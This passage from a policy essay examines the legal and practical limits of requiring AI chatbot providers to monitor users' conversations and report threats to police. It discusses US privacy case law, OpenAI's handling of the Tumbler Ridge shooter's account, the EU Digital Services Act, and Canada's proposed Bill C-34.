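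The Supreme Court upheld the banking law in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* in 1974. De Mello Barreto highlights three reasons: the government still needed legal process to obtain the banks' records, the law covered particular kinds of transaction, and the records had a clear connection with fighting crime. Bank customers also have little constitutional protection for such records under the third-party doctrine, which holds that people generally give up their expectation of privacy in information they voluntarily give a company.

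Conversations with an AI model are much more revealing than most bank records, and courts have begun to give sensitive digital information more protection. In 2010, a federal appeals court extended the Fourth Amendment to emails stored by a provider. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant for long-term records of a phone's location, even though the phone company holds them. Lower courts applying *Carpenter* tend to consider how revealing the information is, how much of a person's life it covers, and whether people can realistically avoid creating it.

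De Mello Barreto thinks AI conversations score highly on the first two questions. They score lower on the third because a person chooses to type each prompt, but that could change as AI becomes part of ordinary software and harder to avoid at work. A court might therefore strike down a law requiring providers to record everything but uphold a narrower one.

His suggested version would have software look only for defined signs of catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. Providers couldn't send unflagged conversations to the government in bulk, and would have to delete records after a fixed period unless a warrant required otherwise. Police couldn't use the records to pursue lesser crimes. An independent board would watch for gradual expansion of the monitoring, and people could sue over misuse of their data.

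These limits answer many of the objections to client-side scanning, though they would be easier to apply to biology than to hacking, because requests to make a virus more contagious are unusual, while security testers ask how to break into systems every day. A duty to report suspicions can also produce more reports than anyone can investigate thoroughly, as it has in banking. American financial firms filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year, partly because failing to report is riskier for a bank than reporting an innocent customer.

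Such a law would rule out full ZDR for the categories it covered, unless it allowed the records to be kept in the customer's storage. Legislators might trust a regulated bank to keep them, but they couldn't sensibly rely on records kept by an individual suspected of planning an attack. On-device monitoring would therefore not serve the law's purpose, and the law would not reach an open-weight model on a private computer at all.

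### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026, a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. According to the Associated Press's *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company's abuse detection had identified the account for "furtherance of violent activities". OpenAI considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) but decided the activity didn't meet its threshold for a referral.

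OpenAI's head of global policy described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister (O'Leary, 2026). An automated system found the account and passed it to human reviewers, who saw no "credible and imminent planning" of violence. The detector and the ban had therefore both worked, and the disagreement is about what a company should do after it reads a worrying conversation.

The letter also revealed that OpenAI's system for recognising banned users had missed another ChatGPT account the shooter had used. OpenAI discovered the account after the police released the shooter's name. Finding such accounts requires cross-account detection, which OpenAI promised to improve.

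OpenAI had also changed its criteria for referrals some months before the letter. It no longer required a user to discuss the target, method and timing of an attack in a conversation before it considered the danger imminent. Mental health and behavioural experts now help to assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the account to the police if it discovered the account under the new criteria. Daily Sabah's *Canadian probe finds ChatGPT maker OpenAI violated privacy laws* reports that Sam Altman later apologised to the victims for the company's failure to alert the authorities.

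In September, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California, claiming that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy" (Owen, 2026, *B.C. sues OpenAI*). Whether that is true depends on what the Tumbler Ridge shooter wrote, which the public can't judge because the conversations are still secret, and on what the police could lawfully have done about it. Niki Sharma, the province's attorney general, said OpenAI had refused to give the conversations to the government (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). The province's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to produce documents about the case. *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (The Canadian Press, 2026) reported on October 30 that the company was contesting the order.

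The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Suppose OpenAI's reviewers see 10,000 accounts a year with similarly violent conversations, and five of those users later attack someone. Reporting all 10,000 might prevent some of the attacks, but it would also send the police after 9,995 harmless people. Many would be writing fiction, venting anger or asking for help with disturbing thoughts, and some might stop asking for help if they expected a visit from the police. Nobody outside the company knows the real numbers, which would be the most useful evidence for deciding where to set the threshold for reporting.

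The lawsuit could also give AI companies more reason not to monitor conversations. British Columbia's case is strong because OpenAI's staff had reviewed the account. If a court held the company liable mainly for what it knew, a competitor that never checked conversations for violence would face less legal risk. A court could avoid this by also recognising a duty to take reasonable care in looking for danger, but that would raise the questions about compulsory searches described above.

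The EU's Digital Services Act requires a hosting service to tell the authorities promptly when it becomes aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. It also forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor. The Act defines a hosting service as one that stores information provided by its users, and it is unclear whether a chatbot counts. If it does, a company in OpenAI's position would have much less freedom to set its own threshold for reporting.

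### What Canada may require next

The shooting quickly became part of a debate about Canadian legislation. The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* argued that a new online safety law should cover chatbots, because no Canadian regulator had the power to examine OpenAI's decision. Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026) opposed using such a law to make companies report risks they find in private chats.

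The Canadian government introduced the Safe Social Media Act, or Bill C-34, on June 10, 2026. Like Section 2258A, it wouldn't require companies to search for harmful content. However, it would allow later regulations to require technology that blocks uploads of child abuse material.

The bill also would not require companies to report dangerous users. A new Digital Safety Commission would have to issue guidelines on when a service should notify the RCMP about content that gives reasonable grounds to suspect a risk that someone will kill or seriously injure another person. This threshold is lower than the one OpenAI used in 2025, since the danger wouldn't have to be imminent. Each large chatbot company would have to tell the Commission its criteria for notifying police, "if any", how many notifications it made, and why. The company would publish most of this information but leave out the circumstances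 of individual cases.

These figures would help show how many people a given threshold exposes to the police, which the Tumbler Ridge case left unanswered. But the requirement could also affect that number. The Epoch Times' *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, which a Canadian civil liberties group republished, argues that companies will take the requirement as encouragement to report. Police might then receive private conversations that they would otherwise need a judge's permission to read. Torys' *Bill C-34* (2026) puts the maximum fine for breaking the law at 5% of worldwide revenue or $20 million, whichever is greater. A company can't be fined just for ignoring a guideline, but it may prefer to report too much when fines are that large.

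A stronger duty would apply during the conversation. If a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously harm someone, the chatbot would have to stop immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where a human is available. Since January 2026, California has required companion chatbots to refer users at risk of suicide to crisis services, but Canada's version would also cover threats to others.

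This duty is difficult to reconcile with the bill's promise that nobody has to search. Software can't interrupt a conversation about violence unless it checks every message for signs of violence. The bill avoids an outright contradiction because the promise covers only "harmful content", a defined term that may not include a user's private statement of intent. The bill exempts private messaging on social media from its duties, but has no similar exemption for conversations with chatbots.

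The crisis rule requires much less information than police reporting. A detector on the user's phone, or on a provider's server with zero data retention (ZDR), could offer help and keep no record of the conversation. To report someone to the RCMP, a provider must be able to identify the user and, in any careful system, a person must be able to read what the user wrote. A model running privately on someone's own computer would probably fall outside both rules, because the bill regulates large chatbot services and their operators.

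MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reported on December 5 that the parliamentary committee studying Bill C-34 had one day of public testimony left and would consider amendments in the new year. The government has a majority, so it can decide which amendments to accept. British Columbia wants Ottawa to go further. In September, its attorney general, Sharma, asked for changes to the Criminal Code to ensure accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). Even if Parliament passes C-34 in 2027, the government must still create the Commission and set the number of users at which the duties apply to a chatbot.
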